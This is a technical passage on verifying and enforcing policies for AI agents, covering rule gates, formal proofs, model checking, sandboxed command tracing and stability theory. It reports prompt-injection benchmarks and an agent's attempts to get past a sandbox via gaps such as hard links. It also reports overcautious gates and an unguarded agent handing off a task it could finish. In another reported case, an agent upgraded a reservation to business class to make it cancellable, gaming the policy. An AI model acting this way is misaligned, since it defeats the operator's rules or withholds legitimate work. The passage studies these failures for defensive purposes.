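Most of the candidates removed in the reductions from 79 to 10 rules and from 53 to 5 were duplicates, because five readings of one document produce many of the same clauses. Defective candidates made up a smaller share of the removals, but they are more serious than that share suggests. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separately extracted set of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, including an authentication rule that would have refused every call in the airline domain.

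These checks don't need a solver because each one only compares lists of names. But the deadlock check examines one rule at a time, so it can miss deadlocks that two rules create together. Suppose the shop's agent may not look up an order until it has verified the customer, and may not verify the customer until it has looked up the order. Neither rule blocks the tool that would lift its own block, but together they block both tools permanently. Yu and colleagues admit that two rules from their own vocabulary can do this and that NOMOS loads them without flagging the conflict. Finding such a pair requires searching through sequences of tool calls.

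### Violations prevented and work refused

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on an agent using an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. They ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each, with and without the gate. They counted violations among the calls that change data, using a separate set of hand-written rules because counting with the enforced rules would have been circular. With the gate, the share of these calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent in the airline domain and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent in retail.

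The apparent size of the improvement depends partly on how one reads the policy's requirement that the agent get a "yes" before it updates the database. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the rates are only 36.8 and 13.6 per cent without the gate, and 2.6 and 5.3 per cent with it. The airline agent changed data much less often with the gate, 116 times instead of 353, but it still completed 47.6 per cent of its tasks, compared with 39.2 per cent without it. The retail agent's completion rate fell from 52.4 to 50.2 per cent. Neither difference in completion is statistically significant.

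The hand-written rules don't cover every sentence of the policy either. If a clause is missing from both rule sets, it isn't enforced and violations of it aren't counted. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Two clauses for which it had produced no rule accounted for 21 of the 40 violations left in retail.

The loss of legitimate work is clearer in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four simulated settings. The main rule was that the agent could send money, messages or files only to recipients the user had named, though in banking it could also pay anyone the account had paid before. When no attack was present, the gate lowered the share of legitimate tasks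 completed by 5.0 percentage points in travel, 8.3 in banking, 22.5 in office work and 76.2 in Slack, a workplace messaging service, where the share fell from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent. The travel and banking drops are within statistical noise.

The messaging agent fared worst because its job is to act on what it reads. If a user asks it to summarise the article Bob posted, the agent gets the link from a message, which is also how an attacker's link arrives. A rule that allows only what the user named has to block both links.

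An automatic repair accounted for much of the loss. The compiler had attached a condition that reads an argument called "recipient" to tools that have no such argument, including the one that posts to a channel, so the rule never fired in this version of the gate. NOMOS replaced the condition with a broader one that examines any kind of target, which made the rule work but also made it stricter than the policy sentence it came from. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent.

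### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass every structural check and still be wrong. In a third τ²-bench domain, telecom, the policy requires the agent to confirm that a bill is overdue before asking the customer to pay. The compiler produced a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. The rule passed the structural checks because its condition was in the vocabulary, the tool existed and the arguments matched.

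Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rules over recorded conversations of an agent that had worked without a gate. For each pairing of a rule with a tool, they counted how many calls the rule would have refused in runs that the benchmark had scored as successful. The test flags any pairing that would have refused at least 90 per cent of these calls. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition would have refused none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, so the sensible repair was to remove the condition from payment requests and keep it for line restoration.

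The replay takes little extra work because the recordings already exist, but they are imperfect evidence. A run can succeed even though one of its calls broke the policy, so some refusals are correct. In the airline domain, the confirmation rule would have refused 5 of 6 bookings, just below the threshold. Most refusals in these recordings involved agents that had made a second change after a single "yes". The replay cannot test a rule for a tool that no successful run used, such as the one that issues travel certificates.

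A rule that is wrong only in some cases can also stay below the threshold. From the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", NOMOS derived a rule that blocks the tool for updating flights. That tool also changes the cabin, and the policy allows passengers to upgrade from basic economy if they keep their flights. In a sample of 15 refusals under the rule, every request was to change only the cabin, and four of the requests had nothing else wrong with them. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not have revealed it. The researchers found it by having a different model read the refused calls alongside the full policy, then checking that model's objections against the transcripts.

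### What proofs and solvers add

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a language model to translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into the authorization language Cedar. Cedar's software rejects any resulting Cedar policies with syntax errors, conflicts or conditions that can never hold, and another model compares the rest with the original text.

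Mondl and colleagues tested their tool on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of those rules by hand. The tool's policies blocked 167 of 300 recorded runs in which the hand-coded rules were already active, which Mondl and colleagues take as evidence that the tool's policies cover more of the document. However, these policies also blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. An overly strict translation would produce the same numbers, and the experiment measured only coverage, without testing whether the agent could still do its job.

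Some clauses cannot become Cedar rules. Cedar can deny a tool call but cannot stop an agent from giving bad advice in conversation. It also does not store earlier calls, so other software has to supply the history for a clause about the order of actions. How much of a policy can be written as rules depends on the document and the rule language, as it did with Chernov's Kubernetes policies.

In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a formal specification of the policy in Lean, a program that checks the agent's actions, and a proof that the program accepts exactly what the specification allows. If the proof fails, the model can try again. A person still has to compare the specification with the policy but does not have to inspect the program. In the team's own tests on the telecom tasks, an agent scored 32.17 per cent without any checks, 83.77 per cent with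 the Lean programs, and 87.70 per cent with Python programs that people had validated by hand.

The proof starts from the Lean specification, so it cannot detect errors in the written policy or in its translation into Lean. The telecom policy allowed the agent to add "at most 2GB" of data to a customer's plan, but the tasks required exactly 2GB. A program that correctly implemented the written policy would therefore accept 1GB. Bhat and colleagues found the discrepancy by reading a few recorded runs. When they added checks based on such recordings to those from the policy, the score rose from 42.11 to 71.10 per cent. On a safety benchmark, vague wording made the checks too strict. The agent had to avoid calling tools before it had "the necessary information", and the checks tended to block legitimate calls.

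A solver can also compare two translations of the same passage. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this to build test cases for agents, not to control them while they work. A language model translates part of a manual into a list of checks on the agent's tool calls and, separately, into a world model, which describes when each call is possible and what it changes. For a manual about buying office hardware, a check might forbid a purchase order for a monitor that is in stock.

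An SMT solver then searches for sequences of up to 16 calls that pass the checks but break the world model. It also searches for sequences that obey the world model but fail just one check, which suggests that check is too strict. A language model chooses whether to repair the checks or the world model, and the solver runs again. Of 703 generated test cases, 297 passed within five rounds. The researchers inspected these and kept 285.

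Agreement between the two translations is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same language model wrote both from the same passage and could have made the same mistake in each. Anand and colleagues found no such case when they inspected the results, but they do not claim to certify that the checks match the original document. A solver can establish that two formal texts agree, but determining whether either one matches the manual's intended meaning requires human review or evidence that does not come from the same reading.

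### "Only" in one section, "also" in another

In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) used five public access-control policies that exist both as prose and as formal rules. A language model read only the prose and wrote deny clauses, which a trusted component would enforce whatever the rest of the system decided. A program then checked every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy, for any that a clause denies but the formal policy grants.

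Of the 23 clauses that faithfully transcribed an explicit restriction, such as "only managers may approve orders", 16 denied something the policy grants. The person who wrote them had seen the results of the check, so the researchers repeated the exercise with three language models that saw only the prose and a list of attributes. Of the 109 clauses the models wrote, 63 also denied something the policy grants.

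One policy includes the sentence "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices", while another rule lets auditors read invoices. A human reader understands that "only" applies to the part of the document about the sales department, but a deny clause based on this sentence applies everywhere and locks out the auditors. For about 97 per cent of the wrongly denied requests, the permission came from a rule other than the one the deny clause was based on. Limiting each clause to the organisation named in its section heading repaired only 11 of 79 faulty clauses, because the conflicting rule was usually in another subsection about the same organisation.

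Without the check, these sets of clauses would have blocked 16 to 78 per cent of what the two affected policies grant. Users would have seen ordinary refusals, with no sign of an error. Some clauses had the opposite fault and blocked nothing. One restricted "registered private receivers" in a system where all 16 private receivers were unregistered. A search for wrongly denied requests cannot detect such a clause, so Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also require each clause to match at least one request.

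The error rates may not apply to other documents, since all the explicit restrictions came from two of the five policies. The method also requires a trusted set of formal rules, and an organisation that already had one would have little need to translate its written policy. The online shop could use past decisions instead. If a new deny clause would have blocked refunds that experienced staff approved last year, someone should reread the policy sentence it came from.

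### Contradictions in the document itself

Sometimes no translation can be right because the policy contradicts itself. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched for contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its language models should behave. They left the text in natural language because, in their view, translating it into a formal language tends to blur the differences between "may", "should" and "must" and to lose defaults and exceptions.

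The tool VeriSpec divides the document into 405 rules. For each rule, it records when the rule applies, what it requires, how much authority it has, and which examples or exceptions elsewhere in the text affect it. Checking every pair would require more than 80,000 comparisons, so the tool sorts the rules into 32 groups by topic and authority. Rules with different levels of authority never share a group, because the document already specifies which takes precedence. A language model then examines each group. To report a contradiction, the model must describe a concrete situation in which two rules apply and no response satisfies both, and show that the surrounding text does not resolve the conflict.

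VeriSpec reported 13 contradictions, and Xie and colleagues confirmed five of them by hand. In one, a user supplies code with a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and return only the code. One rule requires the model to leave everything else in the user's text unchanged, but under another, code meant for use should normally run. The model therefore breaks the first rule if it fixes the error and the second if it doesn't. The Model Spec's developers responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions.

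These figures come from the tool's developers, who also judged which reports were valid. More than half the reports were wrong, which is tolerable when a person only has to read 13 of them. The more serious weakness is that a language model may miss a contradiction, so a group may still contain one when VeriSpec reports nothing. By contrast, when a solver finds no conflict between two formal rules, none exists in the stated domain.

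## Checking behaviour over sequences of actions

Suppose the online shop gives its customer-service agent two more rules:

1. Do not approve a refund until the customer has a return label.
2. Do not issue a return label until the agent has approved the refund.

Each rule makes sense alone. The first stops customers from keeping goods after a refund, and the second saves postage on claims that the shop will refuse. The rules cannot conflict because they govern different tools, and they clearly allow or deny every request for either tool. For a new claim, however, they deny both requests because each rule requires a step that the other blocks, so no customer ever gets a refund. This is called a deadlock, and NOMOS could load a pair of rules like this without a warning.

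Rules can also loop. If the agent sends every claim without a photo to staff, and the staff's software returns every such claim to the agent, these claims circulate forever. A series of permitted steps can end in a state the shop wanted to rule out. The queries for gaps and conflicts miss these errors because each decision is fine on its own.

### Searching every state

Model checking is an automatic search of all reachable states of a model. A state is the set of relevant facts at one moment, and a transition is a step from one state to another.

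For example, an agent handling a refund claim may approve it after the customer is verified, and the payment tool pays each approved refund only once. If the customer is silent for ten minutes, the session times out and the customer must verify again. Three yes/no facts describe the claim: whether the customer is verified, whether the refund is approved, and whether it is paid. Only six of the eight combinations can occur, because a refund cannot be paid without approval.

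| State | Verified | Approved | Paid | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | verify (to B) |
| B | yes | no | no | approve (to C), time out (to A) |
| C | yes | yes | no | pay (to D), time out (to E) |
| D | yes | yes | yes | time out (to F) |
| E | no | yes | no | verify (to C), pay (to F) |
| F | no | yes | yes | verify (to D) |

The designer also needs a temporal property, a statement about the order of events in a run. Here the property is "never refund before verification", meaning that the customer must already be verified when the agent pays the refund.

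The search starts at A and finds B. From B it finds C, and from C it finds D and E. In E the customer is no longer verified and somebody else may be at the keyboard, but the agent can still pay. The model checker stops and returns the counterexample: verify, approve, time out, pay. Because the search visits the states closest to A first, the designer knows that no shorter run breaks the property.

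The shop can repair the error by making a time-out cancel the approval. The repaired model again has six reachable states, and the only payment starts from a state where the customer is verified. A run may go on forever but can only move among those six states, so the search has covered runs of every length.

The same search finds deadlocks, which are states with no next step where the designer expected one. In the return-label example, the first state is a deadlock. A counterexample to a progress property is a loop. In the repaired model, a customer can verify, get an approval and time out over and over, so the refund never arrives. The designer can exclude such runs by adding a fairness assumption, for instance that an agent with infinitely many chances to pay eventually takes one.

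### Temporal operators

"Never refund before verification" could mean only that the customer must have verified at some point before the payment. The counterexample satisfies this weaker reading, since the customer did verify earlier, but not recently enough for the stricter one. To write the rule in temporal logic, the designer has to choose between the two readings. In the formulas below, ¬ means "not" and → means "if ... then".

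| Symbols | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| □p | p is true now and always will be | □(pay → verified): at every payment, the customer is verified |
| ◇p | p is true now or at some later time | ◇answered: the customer eventually gets an answer |
| p U q | p stays true until q becomes true, and q must become true | ¬pay U verified: no payment until verification, which must happen |
| p R q | q stays true up to and including the moment p becomes true, or forever if p never does | verified R ¬pay: no payment before the first verification |
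| □◇p | p keeps happening | □◇checkInbox: the agent never stops checking its inbox |

The faulty model satisfies "verified R ¬pay" and violates "□(pay → verified)". The version with U would instead fail because the customer may leave without ever verifying, which the agent can't prevent. Designers often combine operators, as in "□(claim → ◇answered)", which means that every claim eventually gets an answer.

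### State explosion

One claim has six reachable states, but ten independent claims have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. Every further yes/no fact can double the total. This growth, called state explosion, is the main limit on model checking, and there are several ways to reduce it:

- Abstraction merges states that the rules treat alike. If the only threshold is $100, the model needs two amounts, "up to $100" and "above $100". The merged model must keep every behaviour of the original, or the search could miss an error.
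- Partial-order reduction avoids trying every order of unrelated steps. If the agent looks up one customer's order and replies to another customer, one order of the two steps is usually enough.
- Symbolic model checking stores a large set of states as one formula instead of listing them.
- Bounded model checking asks a solver for a violation within a fixed number of steps. It is good at finding errors, but a clean result says nothing about longer runs. The solver search by Anand and colleagues, with its limit of 16 tool calls, has this weakness.
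- Compositional checking examines one component at a time and assumes something about the others, which the designer must then justify separately.

### Separating decisions from physics

A robot or an aircraft is harder to check because its position and speed can take endlessly many values. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, avoid most of these values by checking the decision-maker separately. In their architecture, continuous control software flies the aircraft, and the decision-maker is a separate program that decides where to go or what to do about a fault. It rarely needs an exact sensor value. It usually receives an alert that some threshold has been reached, and an alert is either present or absent.

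The decision-maker is a rational agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A plan might be "if the goal is to eat, and I believe that I have money and no food, go to the shop". Because beliefs and goals are stored as data, a property can refer to them, and an auditor can find out why the agent made a choice.

In this method, engineers first model the decision-maker and the information it can receive. They then model check the decision-maker against every combination of that information, without assuming anything about how the world behaves. Next, they add facts about the environment established by other methods, such as mathematical analysis of the path planner, and derive properties of the whole system. If the agent or the knowledge of the environment later changes, they redo only the corresponding part.

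In one example, a robot searches a disaster area for survivors. Fisher and colleagues verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If engineers can also show that the sensors detect people reliably and the motors work, they can conclude that the robot has actually found someone or the area is actually empty. Without reliable sensors and working motors, the robot may leave a person under the rubble and still satisfy the verified property.

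Another example is a satellite that should stay on a set path. Nobody can prove that it will never leave the path, since a broken fuel line could push it off. The researchers instead verified that once the satellite detects it is off the path, it forms an intention to return. Their attempts to prove that it would succeed exposed several bugs. In one, a request to move elsewhere arrived during the recovery, and the satellite tried to go to two places at once.

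Fisher and colleagues defend their focus on choices by comparing the agent to a person, whose behaviour we call safe if they considered all the information they had and competently made the safest decision they could. They add that aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot will act safely, whereas an agent's choices can be examined in detail. The comparison has some force, but people on the ground also care whether the information was right, because an agent with poor sensors can make the safest decisions it can and still crash. The approach also needs beliefs that a program can read. A language model has no list of beliefs to inspect, so in the customer-service agent the method suits the rules around the model much better than the model itself.

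Beliefs can also conflict with rules while an agent operates. Qu and Veres, in *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning*, use model checking to examine whether a robot's rules, beliefs and actions are consistent. Suppose one rule sends a robot to its charger when the battery is low, and another forbids it to enter a room it believes is occupied. The rules conflict if the battery is low and the robot believes someone is in the charging room. A designer could find this conflict in advance by including that belief in the operating domain, but a robot that acquires new rules or beliefs may need to check again before it acts.

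### Twenty-three properties for an unmanned aircraft

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues applied this approach to the Executive, the program that makes high-level decisions for a simulated aircraft. The Executive moves the aircraft through phases such as taxiing, cruising and emergency avoidance, and regularly checks the other systems for updates. The researchers translated seven requirements from the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow, and 15 from expert interviews about airmanship, the unwritten good practice expected of a pilot. A second version of one rule, which uses physical distances, brought the total to 23 properties.

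The tool, Agent JPF, runs the Executive's own program instead of a separate model of it. Whenever more than one thing could happen next, such as an alert arriving or not, it explores each possibility. This removes the risk that an engineer models the program wrongly, but Agent JPF is slow. Webster and colleagues say that ordinary model checkers take seconds, while tools that run the program can take minutes, hours or days. The Executive queries its subsystems one at a time, partly because this reduces the number of states.

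Some of the translations are looser than the rules behind them. Three separate rules about collisions became the same formula:

□(believes there is an intruder aircraft → ◇believes it is in the emergency-avoidance phase)

The operator ◇ sets no deadline, so an Executive that reacted far too late would still satisfy this formula. The formula also relies on the route planner to steer the right way. The formula for the weather rule, by contrast, is too strict. The rule forbids a flight to begin while the destination is out of radio contact and has bad weather, but the formula requires an aircraft that has once met these conditions to stay at the ramp forever, even if the weather improves.

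To check a real distance, the researchers built a small physical model in which another aircraft approaches head-on at the same height. The property to check was that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other. With the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, the model has only one run, so the check is close to an ordinary test, although the tool examines every step. They then let the tool vary the range in one-metre steps from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet, and the property held throughout. This covers about a thousand versions of one encounter, but none with a second intruder, an approach from the side or a faulty sensor.

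One of the 23 properties failed for an earlier version of the Executive. The team traced the cause, corrected the program and ran the model checker again. I think finding and correcting this error is stronger evidence that the method is useful than the properties that passed at once.

### Proof by induction

Model checking needs a finite model, or an abstraction that makes it finite. Induction also works on infinite models, because the proof only has to show that an invariant holds at the start and that each step preserves it. The earlier proof that refunds never exceed the price of an order is an example.

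For the session that times out, a natural candidate for the invariant is "if the refund has an approval, the customer is verified". It holds at the start because there is no approval yet. Verifying the customer cannot break it, approving requires a verified customer, and paying changes neither fact. In the faulty version, a time-out removes the verification but leaves the approval in place, so the proof fails at the step that causes the error. In the repaired version, a time-out removes both, and the proof succeeds. The same proof covers one claim or ten million because it does not involve listing the states.

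One drawback is that somebody has to find the invariant. A failed proof is also less informative than a counterexample from a model checker, because it may mean only that the candidate invariant was too weak, as "d is not negative" was for the braking robot.

### Checking a plan before the first tool call

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses proof to check plans that a language model writes. Before acting, the model writes its plan in a small programming language whose states, tool calls and guards a verifier can read. Soteria then translates the plan for Dafny, a program verifier that relies on an SMT solver, and checks three things.

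The first check covers tool contracts. A contract has a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which the tool guarantees afterwards. Dafny tracks the facts established at each point in the plan and checks that they imply the next tool's precondition. The second check, progress, requires every state to be reachable and at least one guard to be true wherever the plan branches. The guard requirement is the gap query again, applied to each branching point. The third check is policy compliance. Dafny keeps a log of the calls along every path, and the policy must hold for the log at every end point.

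In the paper's example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking and cancels if there are at most 24. The guards "at most 24" and "more than 24" cover every case, so the plan cannot get stuck. But the policy also requires a check that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. One path logs a cancellation without first making this check, so Dafny rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool. The model then receives the error and tries again, up to eight times.

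Soteria rejects plans that contain loops, so these proofs cover only a finite set of paths, not runs of unlimited length. The planner can keep plans short by calling sub-plans that Dafny has already verified, and it needs only their contracts to do so. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 planning attempts with sub-plans produced a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

A verified plan helps only if the agent follows it. By default, Soteria gives the language model the plan as guidance, and the model can still call other tools. On 50 airline tasks, agents with verified plans and sub-plans broke the policy 12 times with one model and 22 times with another, compared with 13 and 27 times with unverified plans. Violations fell to zero only when the researchers added a monitor that checks each tool call against the policy before it runs.

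With its monitor, Soteria had no violations in 207 tasks, whichever of four language models it used. The researchers counted violations using the same 98 formulas that the monitor enforces, and they corrected and added formulas while auditing the results, so this result is weaker than it sounds. Task completion is a better test. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88 per cent of the airline tasks and 90.4 per cent of the retail tasks, while the best alternatives completed 70 and 53.5 per cent, even counting runs that broke a rule. On a third set of tasks, involving files and documents, Soteria completed 18.6 per cent. The same model without any guardrail completed 30.2 per cent, but most of its runs broke a rule.

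The advantage may also be smaller for other models. When He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent success without violations. A simpler rule monitor averaged 48 per cent, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

Planning raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from about 32 to 80 cents, because the agent makes a new plan after every message from the customer. Median planning time was 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model. On the file and document tasks, which need only one plan, Soteria cost less than half as much as the unguarded agent.

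### An invariant for any number of commands

Coding agents are harder to check because they can run almost any command, and the text of a command may not reveal what it does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records the requests the command makes to the operating system. From these requests it infers a sequence of simpler actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the command's changes permanent. Otherwise it discards the changes.

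Whether the policy allows an action depends on what the agent has already done. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file and then repeats the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because copying the inventory also copied its "sensitive" label. The label stays with the data through any number of intermediate files.

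The policy has 24 rules, and the researchers proved seven invariants about it in Lean. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context, the text that the language model can see. Labels rise from public through internal and sensitive to secret, and the context carries the highest label of anything the agent has read. The proof assumes that this label starts no higher than sensitive. Tether has 11 kinds of action, and nine of them do not change the context's label. The other two, reading a resource and receiving data from the network, could raise it to secret only if the source were secret. In that case the policy denies them, and a denied action changes nothing. The label therefore stays at or below sensitive, however many actions the agent takes.

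A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them, but people still need to read the seven statements and decide whether they match what the user wants.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. A monitor based on a language model blocked 315 of the attacks and stopped 155 harmless runs. When the monitor also received Tether's policy as text, it blocked 307 attacks and stopped 55 harmless runs.

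The researchers counted a run as "in scope" only if Tether could trace every action, which excluded runs that used databases or background programs. They also refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, so the perfect score does not come from an independent test. By their count, between a fifth and a third of the benchmark runs could be judged only by understanding the content, which no monitor of this kind does. Of the 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands such as a search through every file, which opens secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents. Tracing also slowed the experiments, though the researchers do not say by how much.

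### Assumptions about the world, the tools and the code

Each of these proofs depends on a model of the environment. The 500-feet result assumes a single aircraft approaching head-on. Soteria's flight rule requires a successful check at some point before the cancellation, but doesn't require the result to still be true when the agent cancels. If the agent checks at eleven, the flight leaves at noon and the agent cancels at one, the formula holds even though the agent has made the same mistake as paying after a time-out.

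Verifying a plan also assumes that each tool meets its contract. Suppose a tool that should return the hours since booking returns days instead. A reservation made three days ago then counts as three hours old, and a verified plan cancels it. Soteria checks each result against the tool's postcondition and stops if the check fails, but 3 is a plausible number of hours and would pass, so the tool itself also needs to be tested.

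Finally, the code must match the model. Agent JPF reduces the risk of a mismatch by running the agent's program, and Tether does so by using one Lean definition for both the proofs and the monitor. But Tether's proofs start from the inferred actions, so they cannot reveal an action that the tracing missed. The researchers looked for such omissions by generating random file operations whose effects they knew, and by asking another agent to get past Tether. That agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed the gaps. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. The final result of zero successes in ten tasks is encouraging test evidence, but it is not part of the proof.

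### The language model behind the gate

Even if every assumption holds, a proof about the gate covers only what the gate blocks. It does not show that the language model chooses well among the actions the gate allows. For example, Tether cannot stop an agent from writing harmful code in a file it is allowed to edit.

Such a proof also doesn't detect excessive caution. In one retail task, an unguarded agent using Opus 4.6 broke no rules, but after identifying the customer, finding the order and looking up the product, it handed the case to a human instead of making the exchange. The same model finished the task with help from Soteria's plan, which specified what to do next but proved nothing about the model's judgement.

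A model can also use permitted steps to defeat the purpose of a rule. In a run without guardrails that He and colleagues describe, a customer wanted to cancel a reservation that did not qualify. The agent upgraded it to business class, which made it eligible, and then cancelled it, and the benchmark gave the run full marks. Soteria would have required a check for flights already flown, which the agent had skipped. But its published eligibility formula tests only whether the reservation was in business class when the agent looked it up, so an agent could satisfy it by upgrading the reservation, looking it up again and then cancelling.

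## Stability proofs for fixed and switching controllers

The robot that parks 0.5 metres from the wall settles because its error shrinks by a fixed factor every second. Few loops can be analysed so simply, and searching all states doesn't help when position and speed can take infinitely many values. Control engineers usually rely on a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. It can prove that a loop settles without calculating any of the loop's runs.

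### Degrees of stability

Let x be the loop's deviation from its target, so the target is x = 0. For a robot, x may contain several numbers, such as the errors in position and speed, and |x| is their combined size. Engineers distinguish three claims about the target:

- It is stable if the loop stays close whenever it starts close enough. For every tolerance ε there must be a δ such that any run starting with |x| below δ keeps |x| below ε forever.
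- It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, runs that start close enough converge to it.
- It is exponentially stable if they converge at a guaranteed pace, meaning |x(t)| ≤ M e^(−βt) |x(0)| for some constants M ≥ 1 and β > 0.

A frictionless pendulum is stable when it hangs straight down, but not asymptotically stable, because a small swing never dies out. The loop dx/dt = −x³ is asymptotically stable but not exponentially stable. Starting from x = 1, it takes about 50 seconds to reach 0.1 and about 5,000 seconds to reach 0.01. The exponentially stable loop dx/dt = −x takes about 2.3 and 4.6 seconds. A designer who needs a robot to park within a minute should therefore ask for a proof that bounds the convergence time as well as showing convergence.

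### Lyapunov's direct method

Lyapunov's direct method needs a function V of the state x that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the energy remaining in a system. If V decreases along every trajectory near the target, the target is asymptotically stable. The engineer can check this without solving the equation of motion, because the chain rule gives the rate of change of V from x and dx/dt.

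Suppose the environment pushes the state away from the target at a rate of x³, and the controller pushes back at a rate of x. The closed loop is dx/dt = −x + x³. Take V = x²/2. Then

dV/dt = x · dx/dt = x(−x + x³) = −x²(1 − x²)

This is negative when x is not zero and |x| is below 1, so the proof covers only starts between −1 and 1. Starts outside this range do not settle. At x = 1 the two pushes cancel and the loop stays where it is, and from x = 1.1 the deviation grows without limit in less than 0.9 seconds. The set of starts from which the loop settles is its region of attraction. A stronger controller enlarges this region. If the controller pushes back at a rate of 4x, the same calculation covers starts between −2 and 2.

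Analyzing only small deviations would not reveal this limit. Near the target, x³ is negligible, so the loop behaves like dx/dt = −x, which settles from any starting point. This approximation correctly shows that the target is asymptotically stable, but not how far away the loop can start and still settle.

With two or more variables, V can keep falling until a run leaves the area where V decreases, and after that the proof no longer applies. The engineer therefore chooses a level c such that the set of states with V below c is bounded and lies inside that area. A run that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise, so "V is below c" is an invariant, like the refund limit. In the example, c is 1/2. For more complicated loops, the set is often smaller than the true region of attraction, and a different V may give a larger set.

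Sometimes V stops decreasing for a moment. For example, the energy of a pendulum with friction doesn't fall at the instant the pendulum turns round, because friction takes no energy from something at rest. In such cases the calculation alone proves only stability. *Physical AI* notes that proving convergence then requires a further argument, such as LaSalle's invariance principle. Here, the argument is that the pendulum can't remain at a turning point unless it is already at the target.

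### Disturbances

The analysis so far assumes that nothing disturbs the loop. A real robot meets bumps, gusts and sensor errors, so its designer also wants to know that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations. Input-to-state stability makes this precise by requiring the deviation to stay below the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting point and fades to zero, and the second depends only on the size of the largest disturbance and is zero if there is none. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* presents this as the nonlinear version of a finite gain and includes estimation errors among the possible inputs.

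A Lyapunov function can also prove that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation. For dx/dt = −x + w, where x is the deviation and w is the disturbance, V = x²/2 changes at the rate −x² + xw, which is negative whenever |x| is larger than |w|. If |w| never exceeds 0.1, a larger deviation shrinks until |x| is at most about 0.1.

For linear loops like this one, stability without disturbances guarantees bounded deviations. This isn't true in general, as Dashkovskiy (2025) points out in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*. In the loop dx/dt = −x + xw, x settles to zero from every start when w is zero, but a constant w of 2 gives dx/dt = x, and x then grows without bound from any nonzero start.

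The earlier loop fails less obviously when a steady push w is added, making it dx/dt = −x + x³ + w. A push of 0.3 moves the resting point from 0 to about 0.34. A push of 0.4 sends the state to infinity, even if it starts exactly on target, because the controller's net pull never exceeds 0.385. The original proof is still correct, but it covers only the case w = 0.

### Settling after the crash

The parking robot with k = 1.5 hit the wall on its first swing, even though the square of its error is a valid Lyapunov function for the loop. That function falls from 1.44 to 0.36 during the step that takes the robot into the wall. An exponentially stable system can also have such a collision, because the constant M in the definition can allow the deviation to grow at first. With M = 3, the deviation can triple before it dies away.

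A Lyapunov function proves safety if one of its sublevel sets avoids the obstacle. Every state with a squared error below 0.25 lies on the robot's side of the wall, and no run can leave that set. A robot that starts less than 0.5 metres from its target therefore never touches the wall. The designer needs a separate argument for other starts.

A barrier function h can be used to prove that a controller keeps a system in safe states. It is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. For a robot that must not hit a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The barrier condition requires dh/dt ≥ −αh for some positive constant α, so h can fall quickly when it is large but only slowly near zero. The robot's approach speed can therefore be at most α times its distance from the wall. With α = 1 per second, it can drive at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away and up to half a metre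 per second from half a metre away.

A robot driving exactly at this limit must initially decelerate at 2 m/s², the most its brakes can provide on a dry floor. On the wet floor, the brakes can provide only half that, so no command satisfies the condition. *Physical AI* notes more generally that a barrier guarantee can fail when actuators have limits or when two barriers conflict.

### Rules that blend feedback laws

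Many controllers use rules to choose among several feedback laws. In a Takagi-Sugeno fuzzy controller, named after its inventors, the rules blend the laws instead of picking one. For example, a robot might have a gentle law for small errors and a firm one for large errors. Each rule has a membership value between 0 and 1 that expresses how well the current state fits its guard. Dividing each value by the sum of all of them gives weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1. If the matrix Aᵢ describes the closed loop under law i alone, the blended loop is

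dx/dt = w₁A₁x + w₂A₂x + ... + wₙAₙx

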